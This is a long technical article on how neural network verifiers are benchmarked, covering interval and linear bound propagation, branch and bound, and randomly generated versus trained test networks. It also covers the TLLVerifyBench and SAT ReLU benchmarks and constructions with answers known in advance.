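# Benchmarking neural network verifiers on randomly weighted networks and on trained image classifiers

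## What a neural network verifier decides and what a benchmark contains

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network's output obeys a stated rule for every input in a given set or to find an input that breaks the rule. The set is usually infinite, so testing the network on individual inputs can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none. A verifier covers the whole set at once, but this takes more computing time. Researchers compare verifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of networks with rules to check. Some of these networks are small image classifiers, while others have random or hand-constructed weights rather than trained ones.

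### The question a verifier has to settle

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and replaces every negative result by zero:

z = Wh + b, then ReLU(z) = max(0, z), coordinate by coordinate.

The last layer has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A neuron is a unit that computes max(0, z), and it is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. For any fixed set of active neurons, the whole network is a linear function of its input, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. All the methods below use this property.

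The margin at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive exactly when the network classifies x correctly. Local robustness is the property that every input close to a chosen input x₀ gets the same class, where "close" usually means that no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than a noise radius ε. These inputs form a box around x₀. For a correctly classified x₀, local robustness therefore comes down to one question: is the minimum of the margin over the box positive? (Papers differ on whether a minimum of exactly zero counts as a pass, so a benchmark has to fix the convention.)

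The method is not limited to robustness. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed how to turn any "and"/"or" combination of linear inequalities on the outputs into a few extra layers at the end of the network. The verifier then only has to find the sign of the minimum of a single number. This problem is NP-hard because of the ReLUs; without them it would be a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently.

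### Unsat, sat and no answer

Verifiers report results in the terms that logic solvers use. The file given to the verifier describes a *counterexample*, which is an input inside the box whose output breaks the rule. "Unsat", short for unsatisfiable, means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds. "Sat" means that one does. A verifier that stops without deciding returns "unknown", and one that is still running at the time limit is recorded as a timeout.

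A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer because anyone can test it, allowing for rounding error, by running the network once on the counterexample. An unsat answer comes with no such evidence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who organise the field's yearly competition, lists compulsory proofs of unsat answers only as a longer-term goal.

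A failed search for counterexamples does not prove that none exist. The standard search is the PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer while staying inside the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten "eight" and ε = 0.1. A PGD attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts found no misclassified version of it, but exhaustive search found one that the network classifies as a "two".

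A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. This definition treats the network as a mathematical function, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that the guarantees of state-of-the-art verifiers did not cover everything a network may do when it runs on real hardware and software. A verifier is complete if it settles every instance given enough time. In practice, verifiers run under a time limit. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, although a longer limit lets it resolve more.

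### Interval bounds

A verifier can prove a property by finding any positive lower bound on the minimum margin, without computing the exact minimum. Bound propagation computes guaranteed bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Its simplest form is the interval method.

The method starts from the box, with centre x₀ and half-width ε in every coordinate. A linear layer takes a centre μ to Wμ + b and a vector of half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. A ReLU applies max(0, ·) to both ends of each interval. Gowal and colleagues estimate that repeating this up to the output takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

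The weakness lies in |W|. With the signs gone, half-widths can only add up, and two quantities that would have cancelled never do. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show it:

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the rule to prove is y > −0.1. As x increases from −1, y stays at 0 until x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0, and then stays there because both terms increase at the same rate. The true range is [0, 0.5], so the rule holds. The interval method puts ReLU(x + 0.5) in [0, 1.5] and ReLU(x) in [0, 1], and subtracting gives [−1, 1.5]. The value −1 would require x to be 1 in one term and at most −0.5 in the other. No input does that, but the interval method does not track that both terms share the same x, so it returns "unknown".

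The distance between the true worst case and the limit that a verifier can compute is the relaxation gap. Here it is 1.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x. The best-known family of such methods descends from CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. Take a neuron whose input z lies between known limits l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active and its output is z. If u ≤ 0 its output is always 0. Neither case needs any approximation. When l is negative and u positive the neuron is unstable, and the method traps its output between two straight lines:

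αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the output to find a lower limit. It replaces each unstable neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It continues through earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain. This gives a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the true output on the box, and whose minimum over the box is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

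In the example, ReLU(x) enters with a minus sign, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 applies. ReLU(x + 0.5) gets the lower line α(x + 0.5). Together they give

y ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.5.

With α = 1 the right-hand side is 0.5x, which can fall to −0.5. With α = 0.5 the x term vanishes and the limit is −0.25 across the whole box, the best any α achieves. α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient descent. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as slower but tighter than methods with fixed slopes. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.25, which is still too large for a rule with only 0.1 to spare.

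The methods so far approximate each neuron separately. Semidefinite relaxation, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, also models how neurons vary together, which usually gives tighter bounds. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, and Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons. Depth is also a problem. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, tested networks with 20 neurons per layer and found that from about ten layers on, the relaxed problem had essentially lost the interior that solvers need for numerical stability.

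### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the remaining gap by dividing the problem. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one where the neuron's input is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is exactly linear in each. The verifier bounds both subproblems, discards any whose lower bound is positive, and splits the others again. It stops when no subproblems remain or when it finds a counterexample.

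For the two-neuron network, splitting on both signs leaves these cases:

- x < −0.5: both neurons are inactive and y = 0.
- −0.5 ≤ x < 0: only ReLU(x + 0.5) is active, and y = x + 0.5, which is at least 0.
- x ≥ 0: both are active, and y = (x + 0.5) − x = 0.5.

The fourth combination is impossible because x cannot be both below −0.5 and above 0. The worst case is 0, which is greater than −0.1, so the verdict is unsat. The verifier has to simplify the linear expression before bounding it, because plain intervals applied to the case x ≥ 0 would still give a lower limit of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

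The choice of which neuron to split first also matters. Splitting on the sign of x alone is sufficient here, since the linear bounds then give at least 0.5 on one side and 0 on the other. Splitting on the sign of x + 0.5 alone works only if the verifier uses the new fact x ≥ −0.5 to recompute the upper line for ReLU(x); otherwise the bound stays at −0.25 and the verifier must split again. Early bound propagation could not use such facts. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) made this possible by carrying each split condition through the bounds with an adjustable multiplier, and reported speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound that calls a linear-programming solver.

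A network with k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty than the total number of neurons. The number of unstable neurons rises with the noise radius, because a wider input box allows more neurons' inputs to change sign. When a network has few inputs, a verifier may do better to split the input box instead of the neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists both options.

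Mixed-integer encoding hands the same case analysis to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng and colleagues describe each unstable neuron, with input z and output p, by a switch δ that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ uδ, p ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces p = z, and δ = 0 forces p = 0, so the encoding is exact. A solver normally begins by letting δ take fractional values, and the last two inequalities then combine into the upper line of the CROWN relaxation. On the two-neuron example, the solver would start from the same limit of −0.25 and would also have to branch.

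Stable neurons need no switch, which let Tjeng and colleagues handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust. Zhang and colleagues noted that Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, could take several hours to find the nearest counterexample for a single input on a network of 300 neurons. Their own incomplete method, CROWN, computed bounds for a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

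### Instances, benchmarks and VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has been held every year since 2020. Teams submit verifiers that read networks and properties in standard file formats, and the organisers run them on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. The 2026 edition compared thirteen tools on 3,618 instances. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the year before, combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

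The competition's terms are now in common use. An *instance* consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances. Ladner and colleagues give the example of an MNIST classifier with 100 input images, each with its own time limit and possibly its own ε.

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier for it has 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so a classifier for it has 3,072 inputs. Both are tiny by the standards of current AI, but verification researchers still use them, partly because complete methods can still settle some questions about networks trained on them.

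### Trained and untrained networks side by side

The 2026 competition included the CORA benchmark, which has nine fully connected classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images. It also included two benchmarks of networks that nobody would deploy: SAT ReLU, whose 100 networks encode randomly generated logic formulas, and TLLVerifyBench, whose 32 randomly generated networks have two inputs each.

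The reason to benchmark on trained classifiers is that they at least resemble the networks people want to verify. But a hard instance from a trained network usually has no independent record of the right answer, so if every verifier that finishes returns unsat, a shared mistake would go unnoticed. Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds, often loose on arbitrary networks, become tight on networks trained to have good interval bounds, so a verifier's high score on such a network is partly due to the training.

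Someone who generates a network instead of using a trained classifier can choose its width and depth and, with the right construction, know in advance whether the property holds. But there is no guarantee that the network is hard to verify in the same way as a real classifier. Why do evaluators use both, and how well does a verifier's result on one kind of network predict its result on the other?

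## Generating randomly weighted networks and knowing what they test

A random network has weights sampled from a probability distribution and is never trained. Evaluators use such networks because a short script can produce hundreds of them, at any width and depth, without a dataset. But every choice in the script affects what the benchmark measures, including some that seem trivial.

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) ran the same verifiers on untrained networks and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, so their paper is a useful running example. Their verifiers check whether the network's output stays positive with probability at least 0.95 when small Gaussian noise perturbs the input. The steps for generating networks are the same in ordinary verification.

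### Size and weights

The evaluator first chooses the number of inputs, the number of hidden layers and their width. Varying one of these while holding the others constant helps show how a verifier scales. A random network meant for comparison with an MNIST classifier should have the same 784 inputs, ten outputs and hidden layers, so that only the weights differ. The number of inputs needs particular care, because a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons when there are only two or three inputs.

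The weights usually come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Two formulas for the variance are standard, each named after the researcher who introduced it. With n_in values entering a layer and n_out leaving it, they are

He: Var(w) = 2/n_in

Glorot: Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

He's formula keeps the numbers at the same scale from layer to layer. A neuron's input is a sum of n_in terms, so its variance is n_in · Var(w) times the mean square of the incoming values. Those values have passed through a ReLU, which sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero and so halves the mean square. The factor of 2 in He's formula cancels this halving. Glorot's formula is a compromise between preserving the signal in the forward pass and preserving the gradient in the backward pass, and it does not account for the ReLU. When layers have equal widths, it gives half of He's variance, so the signal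 shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer.

In a network without biases, the choice of weight variance does not affect the correct answer. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by c multiplies the output by c, and no margin changes sign and no neuron changes state. The variance matters when the network has biases, the property has a fixed threshold, or rounding errors are significant. For instance, Ladner and colleagues do not penalise a counterexample whose output misses the required constraint by up to 10⁻⁴. This tolerance is absolute, so it becomes more lenient as the outputs shrink.

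Wang and Tsiotras draw all weights and biases from a normal distribution with variance 0.25, whatever the width. For a layer with 256 inputs, He's formula would give a weight variance of about 0.008. At that width, their signal therefore grows about 5.7-fold per layer. The biases stay the same size, so they have a large effect in the first layer but very little a few layers later.

### Biases, inputs and the property

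Setting all biases to zero is the simplest option, but then doubling the input doubles the output, so an instance with centre x₀ and noise radius ε has the same answer as one with centre 2x₀ and radius 2ε. Every first-layer neuron also switches between active and inactive at the origin. Instances with x₀ = 0 need random biases, since otherwise the output there is zero and there is no margin to verify. Wang and Tsiotras use x₀ = 0, so their random biases alone determine which first-layer neurons are active at that point.

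The alternative is to use random input points. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1 imitates the range of pixel values, but in high dimensions any two such points have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and ReLU layers with He-initialized weights make their outputs even more similar. A single random network therefore tends to put most of these points in the same class. Thirty points on one network are far from thirty independent trials, so it is safer to draw a new network for each instance.

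An untrained network has no correct labels, so the evaluator has to choose which label to verify. Evaluators usually take the class the network predicts at x₀ and check whether every input in the box gets that class. If they chose labels at random, x₀ itself would be a counterexample about nine times out of ten on a ten-class network. Wang and Tsiotras use networks with a single output and keep only the random draws for which it is positive at x₀. This discards about half the networks but takes almost no extra computation.

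The more classes a random network has, the smaller its initial margin tends to be, and the closer it starts to a violation. For a given input, the scores of a random network without output biases are independent normal draws once the last hidden layer is fixed. The highest of ten such draws exceeds the second highest by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two draws.

Another option is to check whether an output y satisfies y ≤ t for every input in the box. This suits networks that output a quantity instead of a class, but the answer then depends largely on the choice of t.

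Finally, the evaluator repeats the process with different random seeds and saves the seeds and network files. Other researchers also need to know the distribution, because they cannot regenerate the weights from a seed alone. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) describes its networks' weights and biases only as random, so another researcher can copy the network sizes but cannot generate networks from the same distribution.

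### Published designs

Fazlyab and colleagues used networks with two inputs and two outputs, which let them plot how tightly their method encloses the possible outputs. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) measures running time on one special architecture. Wang and Tsiotras used very small networks to check correctness and larger ones to study scaling.

| Design | Inputs | Hidden part | Random networks |
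|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | 2 | One layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons | Three sizes |
| Ferlez and colleagues, varying the inputs | 1 to 30 | 64 linear functions | 20 per size |
| Ferlez and colleagues, varying the size | 15 | 16 to 512 linear functions | 20 per size |
| Ferlez and colleagues, comparing verifiers | 2 | 8 to 64 linear functions (256 to 16,384 neurons) | 30 per size, 240 in all |
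| Wang and Tsiotras, correctness, fully connected | 5 | Two layers of 10 neurons | 30 |
| Wang and Tsiotras, correctness, convolutional | 4 × 4 image | Two layers of 3 channels | 30 |
| Wang and Tsiotras, scaling | Varied, for example 256 | Varied, for example four layers of 16 to 128 neurons | 30 per size |

For the scaling tests, Wang and Tsiotras chose the noise so that 99.7% of it falls within a ball of radius 0.002 for fully connected networks and 0.01 for convolutional ones. For trained classifiers, the radius was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. With 256 inputs, noise within the 0.002 radius can change a first-layer neuron's input by only about 0.016, while the biases have a standard deviation of 0.5, so only about one in forty first-layer neurons is unstable.

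The two halves of the study also sample different things. Each untrained instance is a new network at the same input, while the trained instances at a given size are 30 images on a single network. A success rate of 80% is therefore an average over networks for the untrained instances and over images for the trained ones, so the spread around it has a different meaning. The trained networks also have ten outputs, although each property compares the correct class with only one other class, chosen at random.

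### TLLVerifyBench and its three-quarters of sat answers

The networks of Ferlez and colleagues became a regular VNN-COMP benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, where TLL stands for two-level lattice. A TLL network computes N linear functions of its input, takes the minimum over each of M chosen subsets, and outputs the largest of these minima. Minimum and maximum can be written with ReLUs, for example min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so any general verifier for ReLU networks can in principle handle a TLL network.

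Drawing the linear functions at random may produce an uninteresting network. If one subset contains another, the larger one never has the higher minimum and is redundant. If the linear functions cross only far outside the input box, the network is linear inside it. Ferlez and colleagues draw the weights with standard deviation 0.1 and the offsets with standard deviation 1, then redraw subsets until none contains another. They then solve a least-squares problem for each subset to locate the crossings, and rescale the functions so that the crossings gather around the origin. Their input box runs from −2 to 2 in every coordinate.

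Ladner and colleagues cite this recipe for TLLVerifyBench, but Ferlez and colleagues describe it for their other experiments and took the two-input networks from an earlier paper. The collection has 30 random networks at each of eight sizes, with N = M running from 8 to 64 in steps of 8. VNN-COMP limits each benchmark to six hours, so only 32 of the networks appeared in 2026.

The property is a bound on the single output, and its generator works as follows. It evaluates the network at 10,000 random inputs and notes the lowest and highest outputs. It stretches this range symmetrically to twice its length and picks a threshold t at random inside the stretched range. A coin flip then decides whether the rule is "output above t" or "output below t". Assuming that t is uniformly distributed, the share of sat answers follows:

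- Half the time t falls inside the sampled range. Some outputs lie above it and some below, so either rule has a counterexample.
- Half the time t falls outside. One direction of the rule then holds and the other fails, and the coin picks the failing one half the time.

The sat share is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, so of 32 instances, about 24 should be sat and 8 unsat, give or take two or three. The true share is slightly higher because 10,000 samples rarely hit the extremes of the output. Ladner and colleagues mention that the scheme favours instances with counterexamples but don't give a proportion.

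For nearly every sat instance, the generating script has already evaluated a counterexample among its 10,000 samples. In a third of the sat instances, where the threshold t lies outside the sampled range, practically any input is a counterexample. A program that only tries random inputs, and cannot prove anything, should therefore settle most of the benchmark. Only about a quarter of the instances require a proof, and in those the threshold lies outside the sampled range by, on average, a quarter of the range's length.

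In the published comparison, which had a limit of 300 seconds, Ferlez and colleagues' specialised verifier settled all 240 instances in 17 seconds. Among general verifiers, nnenum settled 193, PeregriNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153. If the generator behaved as designed, about 180 of the 240 instances had counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN must have left some of those undecided even though random sampling would probably have found the counterexamples. These are the tools and settings of 2021, and α,β-CROWN has since won VNN-COMP 2026, but the result shows that a low score on these instances does not necessarily mean weak bounds. The researchers also had to flatten the networks into fully connected layers full of zeros so that general tools could read them, which added to the burden on those tools.

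Their specialised verifier is fast because it exploits the lattice structure. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list its running time as polynomial in the number of neurons for a fixed number of inputs, and add that it can enter only this benchmark.

### What random networks can measure

Randomly weighted networks are most often used to plot running time against size, and the generator can easily distort the curve. When Ferlez and colleagues raised the number of inputs from 1 to 30, the median time rose but the fastest and slowest times barely did. They suspect that their generator "saturates", producing networks that need a roughly constant number of steps however many inputs they have. In their other scaling test, timeouts became more frequent with size, except in the largest networks, which had 512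 linear functions. The researchers had run out of memory while sampling outputs for those networks and had reused the output ranges of networks half the size, which they think explains the exception. Anyone drawing such a curve should check that the share of sat answers and the fraction of unstable neurons stay similar across sizes, because otherwise the curve partly reflects how the networks were generated.

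Small random networks are also good for measuring how tight a bound is. Fazlyab and colleagues computed an ellipse that must contain the output with probability at least 95% and plotted it with 10,000 sampled outputs. The network can produce every sampled output, so the gap between the samples and the edge of the ellipse is an upper limit on how much the method overestimates. On a network this small, a mixed-integer solver could also compute the exact worst case for a bounded input set.

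Their networks have only one hidden layer, however, and a random benchmark of this kind will make a semidefinite verifier look better than it would on a deeper network. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, proved that for a modified version of the attack problem the semidefinite relaxation is exact on one hidden layer under mild conditions, and explained why it is usually loose on several. In tests on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the relaxation was exact in up to 100% of cases for the first layer alone and in none for two or more layers. Even rewriting ReLU(x) as the equivalent two-layer function ReLU(ReLU(x)) weakens the relaxation.

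Depth also exposes numerical problems. Ueda and colleagues observed that semidefinite problems lose their interior from about ten layers on, and random networks of increasing depth can locate this kind of failure with little effort. Using He weights helps ensure that a failure at layer ten is not just the result of values growing or shrinking at every layer.

Random networks are less useful for catching unsound verifiers than their numbers suggest. Wang and Tsiotras used 60 small ones as a correctness check, with heavy sampling as the reference. The statement to prove was true for 49 networks and false for 11. Both versions of their verifier agreed with the reference every time, as did an earlier verifier that splits the input space. The semidefinite verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues declared all 60 statements false, including the 49 true ones. It still counts as sound, since it proved nothing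 false. Only the 11 false statements could have caught an unsound verifier, so this was a much smaller test of soundness than 60 networks would suggest. (Networks with a built-in answer can supply as many false statements as the evaluator wants.)

Random generation provides many independent draws at one size. If a verifier settles some of 30 similar networks in a second and times out on others, the evaluator learns that size alone does not determine difficulty. Training 30 classifiers to find this out would take far more computation. In their scaling tests, Wang and Tsiotras found that splitting neurons layer by layer worked better on fully connected networks, while scoring neurons by their expected benefit worked better on convolutional ones. They found the same pattern on their trained classifiers, though this is one pair of strategies in one study. The semidefinite verifier was no longer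 in the comparison by then. In the scaling tests, it had exceeded the 120-second limit on four-layer networks with 256 inputs and 16 to 128 neurons per layer, and had run out of memory on all the other untrained networks.

### Interval growth at initialisation

The interval method performs especially poorly on random networks, and a short calculation shows how poorly. The calculation assumes a network with He weights, n inputs and n neurons in every layer, and an input box of half-width ε.

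A linear layer takes half-widths r to |W|r. The average absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation s is s√(2/π), and He's formula makes s = √(2/n). Summing over n inputs with average half-width r gives an average of

n · √(2/n) · √(2/π) · r = 2√(n/π) · r.

The ReLU then halves this on average. The simplest case is an unstable neuron whose interval is centred at zero: [−R, R] becomes [0, R], with half-width R/2. A stable neuron keeps the full R if it is active and drops to 0 if it is inactive, and with symmetric random weights both are equally likely. The cases in between also average R/2, because an interval centred at c and its mirror image centred at −c have half-widths after the ReLU that add up to R. One complete layer therefore multiplies the average half-width by

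√(n/π).

For n = 100, the factor is 5.6 per layer, which compounds to about 5,700 over five layers. The factor does not depend on how many neurons are unstable.

A typical small perturbation does not grow. Suppose each coordinate of the input changes by a random amount of typical size δ. The mean square change at a neuron's input is n · (2/n) · δ² = 2δ². About half the neurons are active and pass the change on, so the mean square change returns to δ². The same cancellation keeps the signal at a constant scale.

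A verifier has to handle the worst perturbation, though, so comparing its bounds with the effect of a typical one is unfair. If ε is so small that no neuron changes state, the network is linear on the box, and the largest change in a neuron's input is ε times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Applying the variance argument backwards through the layers gives a sum of about 2√(n/π) at any depth, or 11 for n = 100. For a fifth-layer neuron, the interval method gives 2 × 5,700 ε, or about 11,400 ε, which is about a thousand times the true worst case.

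Linear bound propagation is exact in this situation if the verifier has identified the neurons as stable. With inputs of typical size 1 and ε = 0.001, the input to a fifth-layer neuron has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and can change by about 0.011, so fewer than one neuron in a hundred is actually unstable. But the interval bounds have a half-width of 11, which makes nearly all neurons appear unstable. A verifier that computes its initial bounds l and u with plain intervals would therefore relax, or even split, hundreds of neurons that cannot change state. A random network is a good test for this weakness.

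Smaller weights do not solve the problem. A standard deviation of √(2π)/n would keep the intervals at constant width, but each layer would then shrink the signal by a factor of √(π/n), to 18% of its size for n = 100. The ratio of interval growth to signal growth per layer is √(n/π) for normal weights of any variance. It depends on the number of connections into each neuron and, slightly, on the shape of the distribution. Uniform weights with He's variance give √(3n/8), or 6.1 for n = 100.

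A poor result on random networks is no evidence that the interval method will fail on networks trained to have good interval bounds, like those of Gowal and colleagues.

### Whether randomness makes verification easy

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested a precise version of the idea that random networks are easy for a complete verifier. They might be easy because the proofs that verification is NP-hard use carefully constructed weights, and the difficulty could depend on exact coincidences among those weights that any random noise would destroy.

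The setting is smoothed analysis, which lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks a base network. Each weight and bias q then receives independent normal noise and becomes q + σZ, which is rounded to a fine grid and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The running time is averaged over the noise only, with the base network fixed. The simplex method for linear programming is slow in the worst case but fast under smoothed analysis, which explains much of its practical success.

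Soltanalian builds the base network from a 3-SAT formula, a list of m clauses that each join three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and a literal has the value ℓ = x or ℓ = 1 − x. Each clause gets four neurons:

- three literal neurons, ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), each with output weight 2/3;
- one overflow neuron, ReLU(L − 1/3), with output weight −1, where L is the average of the three literal values.

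When every input is 0 or 1 and k of the clause's literals are true, the literal neurons contribute k/3. The overflow neuron subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, and nothing when k is 0. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output, however many of its literals are true, and a false clause adds 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every fractional input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum over the whole box is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

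The construction has to work despite noise in up to 14m + 4 parameters, so a small difference in output between the two answers would not be enough. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second. Setting the threshold at 19m/60 leaves a gap of at least m/60 on either side, which grows in proportion to the formula's size.

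At noise level σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, the expected bound on the total shift in the output is roughly 0.009m, apart from a small rounding term, compared with a gap of about 0.017m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always correct and fast on average over the noise, for every base network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for all problems in NP (formally, NP ⊆ BPP), which few computer scientists believe exists.

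The result depends mainly on the proportional gap. In a numerical check, Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small network. The noise level at which a guarantee still held half the time stayed near 0.0011 when the gap grew with the number of copies, but fell to 0.0000085 when the gap stayed fixed.

The theorem does not show that a typical random network is hard to verify. It rules out a verifier that is fast for *every* base network, and one family of hard base networks is enough to prove that. In this family, the pattern of connections encodes an adversary's formula, and noise of 0.0005 on coefficients that are mostly between 1/3 and 1 leaves both the pattern and the formula intact. A network with He weights encodes no such formula. Soltanalian states that the result does not predict running times on trained networks, and that it does not rule out fast algorithms when the number of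 inputs is fixed, few neurons are unstable, or the architecture is special. The networks in TLLVerifyBench have a fixed number of inputs and a special architecture, and a fast algorithm exists for them.

The difficulty of verifying ordinary random networks still has to be measured, and it depends heavily on the noise radius. If the radius is tiny, almost every neuron is stable and bound propagation finishes the proof, while at a large radius a simple attack finds a counterexample.

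## Building test networks whose correct answer is known in advance

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team entered a set of small vision transformers, image classifiers built from attention layers, as a VNN-COMP benchmark. No participant found a counterexample on any instance, and the verifier Marabou reported a proof on every one. Marabou's result looked excellent until someone traced the fault behind it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs were unsound because of a fault in Marabou's use of an external solver.

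In the 2026 competition, ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have better bounds or it may have a bug. We can't tell which from the scores in Ladner and colleagues, because no tool found a counterexample. On two other benchmarks, which do contain counterexamples, ACT received ten penalties. SobolBox, another entrant, does not try to prove its unsat answers. It samples and optimises, and returns "unsat" if it finds nothing that breaks the rule. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It still scored full marks on TLLVerifyBench, where the best tools agreed on 20 unsat and 12 sat answers. The published description of the generator implies twice as many sat answers, so the description must be incomplete.

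Known answers remove this kind of doubt, but sat and unsat instances reveal different mistakes. On an instance known to be unsat, every sat claim is false, and a proof within the time limit shows that the verifier's bounds and search are good enough to solve that instance. Only an instance known to be sat can expose a false proof. But most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, the code that computes bounds never runs. A soundness test therefore needs instances whose counterexamples are hard to find.

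### Subtracting a network from itself

Bunel and colleagues reduce every property to the sign of one number's minimum. A twin-stream network fixes that minimum in advance. The builder draws a random network g with one output, copies it, feeds both copies the same input and subtracts:

y = g(x) − g(x) + b, with b > 0.

The output is b for every input, so the rule y > 0 holds on any box and the answer is unsat. In the file, the two copies look like one network of double width.

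If the interval method places g between L and U, its lower limit for y is b − (U − L). For the five-layer random network of the previous section, with 100 neurons per layer and ε = 0.001, U − L is about 23, while typical outputs are near 1. If the verifier can prove that every neuron is stable, linear bounds make the two copies cancel exactly. But if a neuron is unstable, with an input between −R and R, subtracting the upper line in one copy from the lower line in the other leaves an error of at least R/2 times the neuron's weight in the output. The verifier then has to split the neuron in one copy and either prove that the matching neuron in the other copy is in the same state or split that one too.

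Lowering b makes the proof harder without changing the answer. However, the design cannot supply useful sat instances, because with a negative b every input is a counterexample and a verifier would find one on its first guess. A verifier that merges neurons with identical weights would also solve any twin-stream instance immediately.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use a version in which the two halves differ. Their generator, VeriStress-GT, makes pairs of convolutional channels that apply the same filter but add different biases, b and c, with b > c. If the shared filter outputs s, the pair contributes

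ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c),

which is never negative because ReLU never decreases. The score of the correct class is the average of many such differences plus a constant Γ > 0, and every other score is 0, so the margin is at least Γ for every possible input. The two-neuron network from the first section, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), is one of these pairs. Its true minimum was 0, and the best linear bound was −0.25. A builder who sets Γ below the average gap of the pairs forces the verifier to split.

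### Logic formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark by Edoardo Manino, converts 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas into neural networks. A formula with v variables (2 to 100) and c clauses (v to 5v) becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs. A counterexample must make y₁ ≥ 1, which means that every clause is true, and y₂ ≤ 0, which means that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The network therefore has a counterexample if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

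One encoding that fits these counts works as follows:

- Each clause gets one neuron, ReLU(1 − L), where L is the sum of the clause's three literal values. On inputs of 0 and 1 it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. Then y₁ is 1 minus the sum of these neurons.
- Each variable gets two neurons, and y₂ is the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

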